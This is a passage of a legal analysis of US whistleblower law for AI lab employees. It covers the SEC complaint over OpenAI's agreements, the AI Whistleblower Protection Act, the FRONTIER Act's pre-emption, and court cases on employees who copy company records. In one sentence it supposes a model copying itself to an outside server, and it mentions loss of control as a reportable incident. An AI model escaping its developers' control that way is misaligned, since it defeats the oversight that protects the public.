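The rule came in two months later. In July 2024, the Washington Post published a letter in which anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They made four complaints:

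- the ban on criticism had no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC;
- employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities;
- employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential;
- the agreements made employees waive whistleblower awards.

If the letter described the agreements correctly, at least the second and fourth terms look like clear violations, because the SEC had penalised other companies for similar terms. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements, fine the company for each improper one and make it tell past and present staff about their rights. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Sam Altman, its chief executive, added that the company had never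 used its power to cancel vested equity. After KBR, not having used the power is a weak defence under Rule 21F-17, because a clause can keep employees silent even if the company never enforces it.

As far as is publicly known, the SEC has not fined OpenAI over the agreements. Courts have generally not let private individuals sue under the rule, so employees can't easily enforce it themselves. The SEC has imposed some large fines, including $18 million on J.P. Morgan Securities in 2024, but most have been small for an AI lab.

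The complaint led Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower law for decades, to write to Altman in August 2024 asking for copies of the agreements. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following May.

### Labs that work for the federal government

Federal contracting law already does some of what the bill proposes, though discussions of AI whistleblowing rarely mention it. Section 4701 of title 10 of the United States Code protects employees of defence contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The danger need not involve a broken law, and the statute sets no minimum number of casualties. Section 4712 of title 41 gives similar protection to employees of civilian agencies' contractors. Employees may report to Congress, an inspector general, the Justice Department, the officials who manage the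 contract, or a manager whose job is to investigate misconduct.

In 2025, the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. An employee of one of these companies could argue that section 4701 protects a report about any sufficiently dangerous model, because the clause on public danger, unlike the clauses on waste and mismanagement, doesn't mention the contract. One weakness in this argument is that the statute refers to contractors and grantees, while OpenAI's award was an "other transaction agreement", which isn't subject to ordinary procurement rules. Another is that a court might doubt that Congress meant to cover a danger unrelated to the government's work. The statute also excludes certain disclosures connected with intelligence agencies.

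The Congressional Record's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) is a House bill that would protect contractors' staff when a federal employee ordered the reprisal. That would matter if, for example, an official pressured a lab to get rid of someone who had criticised a military project.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792 in the Senate) would protect employees who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". They would no longer need to connect their concerns to investors or a government contract.

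An AI violation can be any breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second part is the important one because it sets no minimum number of casualties. It also covers danger from any kind of AI, so an employee doesn't have to find out how much computation her employer used. The employee in the previous section's conventional explosives example, whom SB 53 probably doesn't protect, would have a good case under this definition.

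However, the bill defines the violation as a company's failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. An engineer who reports an alarming test result to the Justice Department the day after seeing it may have trouble arguing that the company had already failed to respond. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response or set a deadline for one. If managers have seen the result and decided on a minor fix, she needs a reasonable belief that the fix was inadequate, and they'll call this a technical disagreement. Courts would probably be generous to her, but the drafters could have avoided the problem by protecting reports of the danger itself.

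The first half of the definition also has a gap because it covers only *federal* law. A lab that ignores its published safety framework violates SB 53, a state law. The first half therefore doesn't cover an employee who reports this, and she has to show a failure to respond to a danger instead. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would protect her better.

An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or other means. Emerging means roughly as good as the best systems of the time, so an employee could report poorly guarded weights for the company's newest model, but not for a model from years ago. Because the definition requires that a person could acquire the technology, it would be hard to apply to a model that copied itself to an outside server where nobody took possession of it. The employee would have to report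 that as a danger instead.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer, whatever their jobs, which is a much larger group than SB 53's covered employees. It still leaves out some outside evaluators, because it treats only someone who pays a person for work as that person's employer. A researcher at a non-profit that tests a lab's models without payment from the lab may well be the one who finds a problem, but the lab is not her employer under the bill.

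Under the bill, an employee may report to "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General", to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", to any member or committee of Congress, or to someone inside the company with authority over her or with power to deal with the problem. Internal reports are protected even if she hasn't gone to the government, which avoids the result in Digital Realty. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the bill doesn't require the agency to be federal, so California's attorney general arguably qualifies. It's less clear whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does, because this Commerce Department office doesn't regulate anyone. It tests models with the labs' voluntary cooperation and probably understands a test log better than any other part of the government. The bill doesn't list journalists or the public as recipients.

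### Claims, remedies and waivers

The bill's procedure comes mostly from Sarbanes-Oxley and its remedies mostly from Dodd-Frank.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a claim starts | Labor Department, then federal court if there is no final decision in 180 days | Federal court | Labor Department, then federal court if there is no final decision in 180 days |
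| Deadline | 180 days | Six years from the retaliation or three from learning the facts, and never more than ten | Apparently 90 days at the Labor Department; the Dodd-Frank limits apply to the court action |
| Back pay | Lost wages with interest | Double, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Can an employment contract force the claim into arbitration? | No | Usually yes | No |

The bill's 90-day deadline for complaints looks like a drafting mistake. The bill sends complaints to the Labor Department under the procedure of an aviation safety statute, which gives employees 90 days to file. It also sets a six-year limit for lawsuits, but an employee can sue only after filing with the department. Someone who saw the six-year limit and waited a year to file could lose her claim. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same aviation statute's procedure but sets its own deadline, and this bill could easily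 do the same.

The bill also takes its burden of proof from the aviation statute, and like SB 53's, it favours the employee. This would matter in a case that Sayidali and colleagues describe. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the bill, if she could show that her objections were a protected report and contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would bear the heavier burden of proof.

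Under the bill, an employee who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, double back pay, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. The bill doesn't mention equity, but it forbids discrimination in the terms of both employment and "post-employment", so a company that cancelled a former employee's vested shares because of her report would probably violate it.

Under the bill, no contract could waive or alter these rights, so a lab could not use an exit agreement to defeat a retaliation claim. But the bill is weaker than Rule 21F-17, which lets the SEC fine a company merely for having an agreement that discourages reports. The bill would only void the unlawful clause. A lab could still put it in every new hire's contract without penalty, and employees who don't know the law would continue to believe it binds them.

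### Documents

The bill does not mention documents, copying or trade secrets. It protects a "lawful act" done in "providing information". An employee who gave a regulator a copy of a test log would argue that the log is information and that handing it over is the most natural way to provide it. The company would argue that copying the log breached her contract or trade secret law, so the act wasn't lawful and the bill doesn't protect it.

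Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank contain the same two words, so a court would probably look to earlier decisions under those statutes, such as Vannoy v. Celanese, in which the Labor Department's review board considered an employee who had taken company files. The bill also gives no immunity from a lawsuit over copying files. The employee would still depend on the 2016 trade secret immunity, which apparently does not cover disclosures about dangers that break no law. She could therefore make a report that the bill protects and still be sued over the file she attached to it.

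### Where the bill stands

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill himself.

In late September 2026, he tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure skips the committee and the debate, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Its supporters include the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-sponsors it in the House.

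The bill has little time left to pass, because bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress and the current one ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, someone must introduce it again, and it would start over in committee. Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The change probably doesn't hurt the bill's chances, since its sponsors come from both parties, and the new majority has promised more oversight of AI companies.

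### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state protections

The whistleblower bill would add a federal right. A separate House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), would create national safety rules for frontier developers and pre-empt certain state rules, so states could no longer enforce them. Obernolte introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

The pending bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft released in June, which included whistleblower protections for AI employees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft was then split into separate bills for different committees, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which contains the draft's safety rules, does not ban retaliation.

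Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. It preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the clause. Neither document mentions whistleblowers.

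Section 1102.5 and the general whistleblower statutes of New York and Illinois should survive because they apply to employers of every kind. The survival of SB 53's whistleblower chapter is less certain because it targets AI developers, so the exception for general laws doesn't cover it. But the three areas all concern what the *developer* discloses, reports or submits to an auditor. A rule against firing an employee for her own report doesn't clearly fall within any of them, and I expect most courts to let it stand.

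A lab's strongest challenge would be to the internal reporting channel. It could argue that SB 53's monthly updates to the employee are disclosures about risk to another "person", which section 9 covers.

The bill's indirect effects on employees could be larger. SB 53 created many of the violations that ordinary lab employees in California can report, such as ignoring a published safety framework. If states could no longer enforce those duties, the FRONTIER Act would provide a federal replacement, because it also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and section 1102.5 protects reports of both state and federal violations. But the federal duty begins a year after enactment at the earliest, while section 9 has no delayed start. Until then, a lab could skip a promised test without breaking either law, and an ordinary employee who reported it might have no violation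 to point to. A court could avoid this by reading "new" obligations to exclude laws already in force, though the sponsors' summary suggests they meant to include those laws.

After the first year, employees might have more to report than they do now. Under the FRONTIER Act, theft of model weights or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The developer must report it within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Any California employee who reasonably believed her company had missed the deadline could report the violation under section 1102.5.

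The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to set up a confidential way for developers and any "member of the public" to report incidents. An employee presumably counts as a member of the public. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's, and the bill would not stop a company from dismissing an employee it identified as the source of a report. If Congress passed both bills, the FRONTIER Act would supply federal duties and a regulator, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who reported breaches of those duties to that regulator.

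The pre-emption clause may change. The June draft's freeze on state laws would have expired after three years, but the introduced bill sets no end date. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill to pre-empt only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. SB 53's whistleblower chapter would probably survive under that version, because a state law that forbids retaliation is stricter than a federal law with no provision on it.

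## Can a company dismiss an employee for copying the records?

In many cases it can, because most whistleblower statutes protect an employee's report but don't deal with how she got the document that supports it. A company accused of retaliation can therefore answer that it dismissed her for breaking its confidentiality rules. Courts weigh the company's and the employee's interests case by case. Always accepting the company's answer would let it dismiss almost any whistleblower who brought proof, while never accepting it would let an employee who expected to lose her job protect herself from dismissal by copying files. The leading decisions come mostly from discrimination law, where employees often copy personnel records to prove unequal treatment.

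### Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance

Kathleen Niswander handled claims for an insurance company from her home. In 2003 she joined a class action that accused the company of paying women less than men, and she came to believe that her supervisor was punishing her for joining. In September 2005 the lawyers in the class action asked her for any documents that might help. She had none about pay, but she sent emails about her performance and claim files that held policyholders' personal information. The claim files contained no evidence of retaliation, but they reminded her of times she thought it had happened. The company received the documents through the lawsuit and dismissed her that December for breaching its privacy policy.

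She lost her retaliation claim in the Sixth Circuit's *Niswander v. The Cincinnati Insurance Company* (2008), a decision of the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, one of the laws she relied on, protects employees who take part in a discrimination case or who oppose discrimination in a reasonable way. To decide whether it was reasonable to hand over confidential documents, the court considered six factors:

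1. how the employee obtained the documents;
2. to whom she gave them;
3. what they contained, including how confidential they were and how relevant to her claim;
4. why she handed them over, and whether she was answering a formal request for evidence;
5. the scope of the employer's privacy policy;
6. whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Niswander had proper access to the files and gave them only to her lawyers, which counted slightly in her favour. But she had searched them for evidence instead of coming across it by chance, and she could have written notes about the incidents without sending anyone's personal details. Her admission that she had nothing to support the pay claim hurt her case most. The judges said their analysis would have been different if the documents had reasonably supported that claim, or if she had reasonably believed they did.

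Two of the three judges wrote separately about whether an employee may copy records when she could have kept her evidence without breaking the rules. Judge McKeague thought she never may. Judge Gilman, who also wrote the main opinion, thought copying might still be reasonable, for example when an employee who reasonably believes she is suffering discrimination takes documents to a lawyer for advice. McKeague's view would defeat most claims by AI lab employees, because they can nearly always describe a test log to an official instead of sending it.

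### Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright

Joyce Quinlan was the executive director of human resources at Curtiss-Wright, a manufacturer. In 2003 the company promoted a man with less experience and made him her supervisor. She consulted lawyers and then, without telling them, searched files she could access for her job and copied more than 1,800 pages. Some listed colleagues' salaries and Social Security numbers. She had signed an acknowledgement that the company's code of conduct barred private use of confidential information. After she sued for sex discrimination, her lawyers gave the company the pages in the normal exchange of evidence. She later copied her new supervisor's performance appraisal, and her lawyers used it when they questioned him under oath. The company then dismissed her and accused her of theft.

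Quinlan won in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (2010), by five votes to two according to Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers With Little Protection* (2010). The majority expanded the Niswander test to seven factors and explained which facts would help each side. Whistleblower Network News' *New Jersey Supreme Court answers a document dilemma* (2010) reproduces the first six, and the New Jersey Supreme Court restated the last in State v. Saavedra, a later criminal case:

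1. How the employee got the document. It helps her if she came upon it innocently in the ordinary course of her work.
2. What she did with it. Sharing it with a lawyer to assess or pursue a claim helps her, while passing it to colleagues who have no right to see it helps the employer.
3. What it contains. The employer's interest is strong if the document is privileged, reveals a trade secret or includes other people's personal information.
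4. Whether she broke a clear confidentiality policy, and whether the employer routinely enforced it.
5. How relevant the document was, compared with the disruption that its disclosure caused.
6. Why she copied it instead of describing it to her lawyer. It helps her if the employer would probably have discarded or destroyed the document, or if someone might have questioned its authenticity.
7. The broad purpose of the law against discrimination, and how the ruling would affect the balance between employers' and employees' rights.

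The majority held that the company could dismiss Quinlan for copying documents, including the appraisal, but not for her lawyers' use of the appraisal in her case. Seyfarth's *An Employee is Stealing Company Documents… That Can't Be Protected Activity, Right?* (2013), a note for employers, lists what counted in her favour. She gave the appraisal only to her lawyers, it was directly relevant, its disclosure didn't disrupt the business, and she had some basis for thinking that the company would not have produced it. The trial judge had asked the jury whether the company dismissed her for taking documents or for pursuing her claim, and the jury decided it was the latter.

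The jury awarded her $4,565,479 in compensation, including $3,650,318 for future losses, and another $4,565,479 in punitive damages, according to Gibbons Law Alert's *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright*. The often-quoted judgment of $10,649,117 also includes legal fees. But in April 2012 a lower appeal court upheld the finding of retaliation and ordered a new trial on future earnings and punitive damages.

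In dissent, Justice Albin called the majority's distinction "hair-splitting" and warned that "employee theft may actually pay" (Fisher Phillips, *When Is It Okay for an Employee to Steal Trade Secrets*). An employee can't use a document without first taking it, and the employer often learns of the taking only through the use, so it is hard to see how a manager could be angry about only one of them.

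That objection is good against the distinction as a general rule, but less persuasive on Quinlan's facts. The company already knew about the 1,800 pages and dismissed her only after her lawyers produced a document that damaged its defence. A jury could reasonably infer its motive from that timing. A company that dismissed an employee on the day it discovered the copying would have a much better case. The majority accepted this, and cautioned that "the risk of self-help is high" because a jury may believe the employer.

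The distinction between copying records and using them would probably help an AI lab employee less than it helped Quinlan. An employee who emails a log to a regulator copies and uses it within minutes, and her employer is likely to learn of both at once. She would need other evidence of the employer's motive, such as a manager's messages complaining about the report, or colleagues who copied similar files for harmless reasons and kept their jobs.

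### Vannoy v. Celanese

Unlike Niswander and Quinlan, who gave their documents to their own lawyers, Matthew Vannoy sent his to a federal agency. He administered the corporate credit card programme at Celanese, a listed chemical company, and complained internally about millions of dollars in undocumented expenses. He also filed a claim with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which pays rewards for information about unpaid tax. To support the claim, he emailed company documents to his personal account, some of which contained colleagues' identifying information. Parker Poe's *DOL Upholds Employees Unauthorized Taking of Confidential Business* (2011) says that he used the company's computer system without authorisation. Celanese put him on paid leave and later dismissed him. In January 2008 he complained to the Labor Department under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

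In *Vannoy v. Celanese Corporation* (2011), the Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board reversed a department judge's ruling for Celanese. The board held that taking confidential information may be protected, depending on the circumstances, according to Ellis and Weimer in *New SOX Decision US Department Labors ARB Expands Whistleblower Protection Yet*. It sent the case back for a hearing on whether the employee's copying was lawful conduct of the kind Sarbanes-Oxley protects. The board also recognised a conflict between company confidentiality rules and government reward programmes. It would be odd for Congress to pay people for inside evidence of wrongdoing but let employers dismiss them for supplying it.

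Vannoy won the second time, in July 2013, when Judge Clement Kennington found that Celanese had retaliated against him, Orrick's *SOX Gone Wild* reports. The judge ruled that the copying was protected, was not unlawful and was not a valid reason to dismiss Vannoy, according to *Judge*, a post by The Employment Law Group, a firm that represents whistleblowers.

Vannoy's case is the most helpful of the three for someone who sends records to a regulator, because his copying was itself protected, unlike Quinlan's. But the 2013 ruling was one judge's decision on particular facts, and it came five and a half years after Vannoy complained. The board's 2011 decision carries more authority but establishes only that copying *may* be protected. Vannoy also had the advantages of reporting on a programme he ran and reporting to an agency that had invited such reports. An AI lab employee who reports a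 dangerous model to a state official has the first advantage if she worked on the model, but no equivalent reward programme supports her.

### Copying that the company discovers later

Sometimes a company dismisses an employee for an unlawful reason and later learns that she had copied its files. Lawyers call evidence of the copying "after-acquired evidence." In the leading case, McKennon v. Nashville Banner (1995), the Supreme Court held that such evidence reduces what the employee can recover but does not defeat her claim.

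Christine McKennon had worked for the Banner, a newspaper publisher, for about thirty years when it dismissed her at the age of 62. She sued for age discrimination. When the company's lawyers questioned her, she admitted that during her last year she had copied confidential financial documents and shown them to her husband, as "insurance" in case the company tried to get rid of her. The Banner then sent her a second dismissal letter, saying it would have fired her at once if it had known about the copying. The lower courts threw out her case, but the Supreme Court unanimously revived it, reasoning that the Banner could not have been motivated by something it didn't know when it dismissed her.

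To benefit from the rule, a company must prove that the misconduct was so serious that it would have dismissed the employee for that alone. If it succeeds, she normally can't get her job back, and she can't get front pay, which compensates for wages lost after the judgment. Her back pay normally runs only from the dismissal to the day the company discovered the misconduct.

Suppose a lab pays a researcher $360,000 a year, or $30,000 a month. It unlawfully dismisses her on 1 March 2027 for reporting a danger. On 1 September 2027, in her lawsuit, she hands over a folder of copied files that the lab knew nothing about. She wins on 1 March 2029. Leaving aside interest and anything she earned elsewhere, the calculation is:

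- without the copying: 24 months × $30,000 = $720,000, plus reinstatement or front pay;
- with the copying: 6 months × $30,000 = $180,000, and no reinstatement or front pay.

The folder costs her $540,000 in salary. If some of her shares were due to vest in January 2028, she would probably lose compensation for those too, because that date is after the discovery.

The lab can't rely on its handbook alone. In O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter (1996), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, required proof that the employer *would* have dismissed the employee, which depends on what the employer does in practice. A lab would find this hard to prove if its staff routinely keep work files on personal laptops and its managers have only ever issued warnings about it.

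After McKennon, an employee can also still argue that her copying was not misconduct. The Supreme Court assumed that the copying in that case was misconduct, because nobody had seriously disputed it. If an employee shows that a statute protected her copying, as Vannoy did, the company has discovered no wrongdoing and her back pay should continue.

### What usually decides these cases

Authorised access helps an employee but isn't enough. In O'Day, an engineer who had been denied a promotion searched his supervisor's desk that night, copied papers from a file marked "personal/sensitive" and showed them to a colleague. The Ninth Circuit called this a serious breach of trust and held that it was not protected. In Kempcke v. Monsanto (1998), a manager found documents on his company-issued computer that seemed to show a plan to remove older managers. The Eighth Circuit let his claim go ahead even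 though he had refused to return them. Most AI lab employees would fall between these cases. A researcher may have permission to open thousands of files on a shared drive but no work reason to open most of them. Niswander also had legitimate access to her files, but the judges still held it against her that she had searched them for evidence.

A document's relevance probably matters more than whether the employee had access to it. Niswander's claim files proved nothing, while Quinlan's appraisal was central to her case. An employee who takes a document should be able to explain what it shows and why she needs it for her report.

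Neither test lists quantity as a factor, but it affects nearly all the factors they do list. The more an employee takes, the less likely she is to have read or needed each document, and the more personal data and trade secrets she will have taken with the evidence. Quinlan took 1,800 pages and won, but her case is weak support for copying in bulk because her win concerned the use of a single appraisal.

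The choice of recipient can make up for some other weaknesses. Showing the papers to a colleague counted against O'Day, but giving his to a lawyer did not count against Kempcke. A regulator named in the whistleblower statute should be at least as acceptable as a lawyer, since the legislature chose it. But in Tides v. Boeing (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two auditors who had given information to a newspaper.

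The hardest requirement for a whistleblower is to show that she had no less intrusive way to preserve the evidence. An employee who is already suing can ask the court to order her employer to produce a document, so judges see little need for her to copy it herself. An employee who has a safety concern but no lawsuit can't do this. She can describe the log to an official and leave him to ask for it, but he may not open an investigation on her word alone, and the company may have overwritten the log by then. Courts applying the Quinlan test consider that risk, but she needs some evidence of it, such as a policy of deleting logs after 90 days, and a general distrust of management probably isn't enough.

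### Which decisions bind courts in California

None of these decisions determines how a California state court must apply the state's own whistleblower laws. The California Supreme Court does not appear to have settled whether section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects copying, and SB 53's whistleblower chapter is too new for the court to have ruled on it. A state appeal court disapproved of self-help in Pillsbury, Madison & Sutro v. Schectman (1997), but that case concerned the return of documents, not a dismissal.

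| Decision | Effect in California |
|---|---|
| McKennon | Binds every court on federal age discrimination claims, and courts apply it widely to other federal employment laws |
| O'Day | Binds federal courts on federal age discrimination claims, and is persuasive elsewhere |
| Vannoy (2011) | Guides Labor Department judges in Sarbanes-Oxley cases from any state, but does not bind federal or state courts |
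| Niswander, Quinlan | Persuasive only |

California has its own version of the McKennon rule. In Salas v. Sierra Chemical (2014), the state's Supreme Court held that after-acquired evidence limits an employee's remedies under California's employment discrimination law but doesn't defeat the claim. A court would probably apply the same rule to a whistleblower claim.

Even if a California court borrowed the Niswander factors, the employee would have an advantage Niswander lacked. Niswander had to prove that her employer's stated reason was a pretext, and the Sixth Circuit said an employer's honest belief in its reason was enough to defeat her claim. Under section 1102.5 and SB 53, once the employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company bears the heavier burden of proof. It can't meet that burden just by pointing to a signed confidentiality agreement, particularly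 if it has tolerated similar breaches by people who reported nothing.

### The engineer's log, folder and memo

Assume that one of the two California statutes protects the report that the engineer in the running example emailed to the Attorney General. The other factors come out differently for each of the three items she attached:

| | Twelve-page incident log | Folder of 4,000 files | Lawyers' memo |
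|---|---|---|---|
| Access | She uses it in her work | She may have been able to open the files, but hardly needed all of them | Depends on whether the company meant her to have it |
| Relevance | Central to the report | Slight for most of the files | Possibly high |
| Confidential content | Perhaps some trade secrets | Model designs, which are valuable trade secrets | Privileged legal advice |
| Less intrusive way | She could describe it, but the company might alter or delete it | She could pick out the few relevant files | She could report the underlying facts without the advice |

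The employee has a good argument that copying the log was reasonable. The company's best reply is the trade secret exemption in section 1102.5. If the log contains no trade secrets, the company can rely only on its confidentiality policy, and a court that allowed a dismissal on that ground alone would remove most of the statute's protection.

She could lose her claim over the log because of the folder. If the company knew about both when it dismissed her, it will say that it would have dismissed anyone who sent out 4,000 files of model designs. It may well prove this by clear and convincing evidence, especially if it has dismissed other people for bulk downloads. She would then lose even if the log had also angered her managers.

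The result changes if the company didn't know about the folder when it dismissed her. Managers might dismiss her because they suspect she has reported something, and see the email only after she sues. The dismissal would still be unlawful, but the McKennon rule would probably end her back pay on the day they saw the folder and prevent her return to the job.

The company can make a similar argument about the memo, though a weaker one if the lawyers sent it to her for her work. Privilege counts against her under both the Quinlan factors and section 1102.5. Her position would have been much stronger if she had sent only the log and told the Attorney General that the other documents existed.

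## Can the employee be sued or prosecuted for the copying?

An employee can be sued or prosecuted for the copying, although one who copies a few relevant records and sends them only to a regulator has good defenses to most claims. The company can sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement or for taking its trade secrets. Prosecutors can charge her under computer access and theft laws.

### The confidentiality agreement

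Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego internet bank BofI, reported suspected wrongdoing to the bank's federal regulator and gave it company documents. According to JD Supra, he printed customers' account information and internal audit reports, emailed his mother a spreadsheet of customers' Social Security numbers, and used his girlfriend's computer to open bank documents. In October 2015 he sued the bank for retaliation, and it sued him within days. Its claims included breach of contract and, according to Berger Montague (2017), fraud and violations of state and federal computer law. Erhart raised 52 defences, and the bank asked the judge to rule that whistleblowing was not a defence.

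In February 2017 Judge Cynthia Bashant let Erhart use whistleblowing as a defence to most of the claims, according to National Law Review's *Court Rules Whistleblowers Can Use Confidential Company Documents to Expose Fraud*. Ballard Spahr's *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2017) explains that she treated his reliance on whistleblower statutes as an argument that enforcing the agreement would violate public policy. Under an old rule of contract law, a court won't enforce a promise if the public interest in not enforcing it clearly outweighs the reasons for enforcing it.

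The judge mainly weighed whether Erhart's copying was "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations. Outten & Golden's *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc* (2017) reports that the judge thought a jury could find that it was, even for the email to his mother and the use of his girlfriend's computer. Zuckerman Law says it helped that Erhart declared he had chosen each document because it related to a specific allegation and had properly opened every one in his audit work. Littler's *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Disclosures* adds that the bank had not shown that he took files wholesale.

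The defence also applied to the bank's claims other than breach of contract. According to Courthouse News, the judge reasoned that if whistleblower laws permit an employee to give documents to the government, her employer can't seek tort damages from her for doing so. Companies often add a tort claim for conversion, which means wrongly keeping someone else's property.

Judge Bashant decided only that Erhart could present his defence at trial. In 2022 a San Diego jury found that the bank had retaliated against him and awarded him $1.5 million. The result is encouraging for employees, but a jury's verdict sets no precedent on copying.

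Mary Cafasso, who worked for the defence contractor General Dynamics C4 Systems, had no such success. After learning that the company was eliminating her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of its files, including lawyers' communications, trade secrets, and a patent application that the government had ordered kept secret. She then sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud on the government and keep a share of the money. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems, et al* (2009), the US District Court for the District of Arizona ruled for the company without a trial, both on her retaliation claim and on the company's claim that she had broken her contract. The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in 2011.

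The Ninth Circuit saw some merit in a public-policy exception to confidentiality agreements for whistleblowers, but didn't decide whether to adopt one, because no sensible version would have covered copying as "vast and indiscriminate" as Cafasso's. An employee who wanted to rely on such an exception would have to explain why she reasonably needed the documents for her claim. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Whistleblowers Not Exempt Confidentiality Agreements* (2011) overstates the ruling by describing the court as refusing to adopt an exception.

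Judge Bashant took her approach largely from that passage, so the two decisions are consistent. Unlike Cafasso, Erhart could explain why he took each document. Neither case sets a maximum number of files. The Erhart ruling came from a federal trial judge, so it doesn't bind other courts.

An AI lab employee also has to show which public policy her report served. Erhart could cite statutes that protect reports of lawbreaking, including section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. An engineer who suspects that her lab has violated SB 53 can cite the same section. If she is a covered employee, SB 53 also bars the lab from enforcing a contract that prevents her from reporting a catastrophic danger. Rule 21F-17 would help her if she reported to the SEC. But an employee who isn't covered, and who reports a danger that breaks no law, can't cite any of these. A court would have to find a public policy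 in favour of her report without a statute that clearly protects it, and the Erhart decision offers little support for that.

Even if a court finds that the employee broke the contract, the company must usually prove that the breach cost it money. A confidential report to one official may cause little loss that a court would compensate. Her greater financial risk is probably legal fees, if the agreement makes her pay the company's fees when she loses. California law makes such clauses mutual, so the company would have to pay her fees if she won.

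### The federal trade secret immunity

Congress gave trade secret owners a federal right to sue in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and included an immunity for whistleblowers in the same law. US Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* contains it at section 1833(b). Each part of the wording limits it:

| Part of the immunity | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "An individual" | Employees, contractors and outside evaluators | Companies and other organisations |
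| Liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law" | Lawsuits and prosecutions, including under California's trade secret laws | Claims based on contract, privacy or computer access |
| Disclosure "in confidence" to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer | Reports made directly, or through someone else | Journalists, campaign groups and foreign regulators |
| "Solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating" | Disclosures made only to report or investigate | Disclosures with a second purpose, such as helping a competitor |
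| "A suspected violation of law" | Suspicions that turn out to be wrong | Dangers that break no law |

The federal exemption covers a broader list of recipients than SB 53 does. Before 2016, it protected only reports to a government body with lawful authority over the violation. Congress dropped that condition, so an engineer could send a trade secret to California's Office of Emergency Services without first working out whether that office has power to act.

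The immunity doesn't cover disclosure to regulators abroad, such as the European Union's AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute, even in confidence. A neighbouring section makes it a crime to take a trade secret while knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. A prosecution over a safety report to an allied regulator seems very unlikely.

Section 1833(b) also protects an employee who discloses trade secrets in court papers filed under seal, which the public cannot read. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, subject to a similar sealing requirement.

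Any agreement an employer makes with an employee or contractor about confidential information must mention the immunity or refer to a policy document on reporting violations. An employer that omits this can still sue the employee, but it can't recover its legal fees or the extra damages that courts may award for deliberate theft, which can be twice the ordinary amount.

### If the danger breaks no law

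The situation in the last row of the table is a serious problem for AI safety reports. Suppose a covered employee sends the Attorney General a log that shows a catastrophic danger but no violation. SB 53 forbids the company from firing her for the disclosure, but if the log contains a trade secret, the company may still be able to sue her over it.

She could reasonably reply that trade secret law mostly punishes people who breach a duty of secrecy, and that SB 53 prevents the company from imposing by contract a duty that would stop this report. If she had no duty to keep the information from the Attorney General, she didn't breach one. But SB 53 preserves duties under other laws, and no court appears to have considered the argument. SB 53 also lacks an immunity of its own, which could have settled the question.

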